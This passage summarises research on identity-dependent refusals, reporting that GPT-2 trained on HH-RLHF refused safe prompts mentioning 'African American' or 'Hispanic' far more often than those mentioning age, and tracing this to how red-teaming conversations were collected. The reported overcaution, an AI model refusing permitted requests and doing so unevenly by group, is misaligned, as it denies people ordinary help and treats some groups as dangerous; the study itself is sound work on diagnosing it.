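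To see whether refusals depended on the people mentioned, Chehbouni and colleagues swapped each of the 50 identity terms into the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and left the wording otherwise unchanged, which gave 2,500 prompts. On safe prompts, the full GPT-2 model refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

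The cause seems to be the prompts the workers wrote. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, where workers were trying to provoke the assistant, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part. A model can therefore learn to associate certain groups with danger, even if every worker labelled every pair correctly. The effect is systematic, and collecting more red-teaming conversations of the same kind would strengthen it.

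The filtered models refused less often for almost all the identity terms, as this explanation predicts. But across all of XSTest, GPT-2 refused safe prompts 10.5 points less often and unsafe ones 12 points less often, so it was no better at telling the two apart, and Pythia became slightly worse at it. The filtered dataset was also smaller, and Chehbouni and colleagues didn't compare it with one cut to the same size by removing pairs at random. They built the filtered dataset to test their explanation and don't recommend it as a better training set. A developer who wanted to keep the red-teaming pairs could instead add ordinary questions about the same groups, each with a helpful answer chosen over a refusal.
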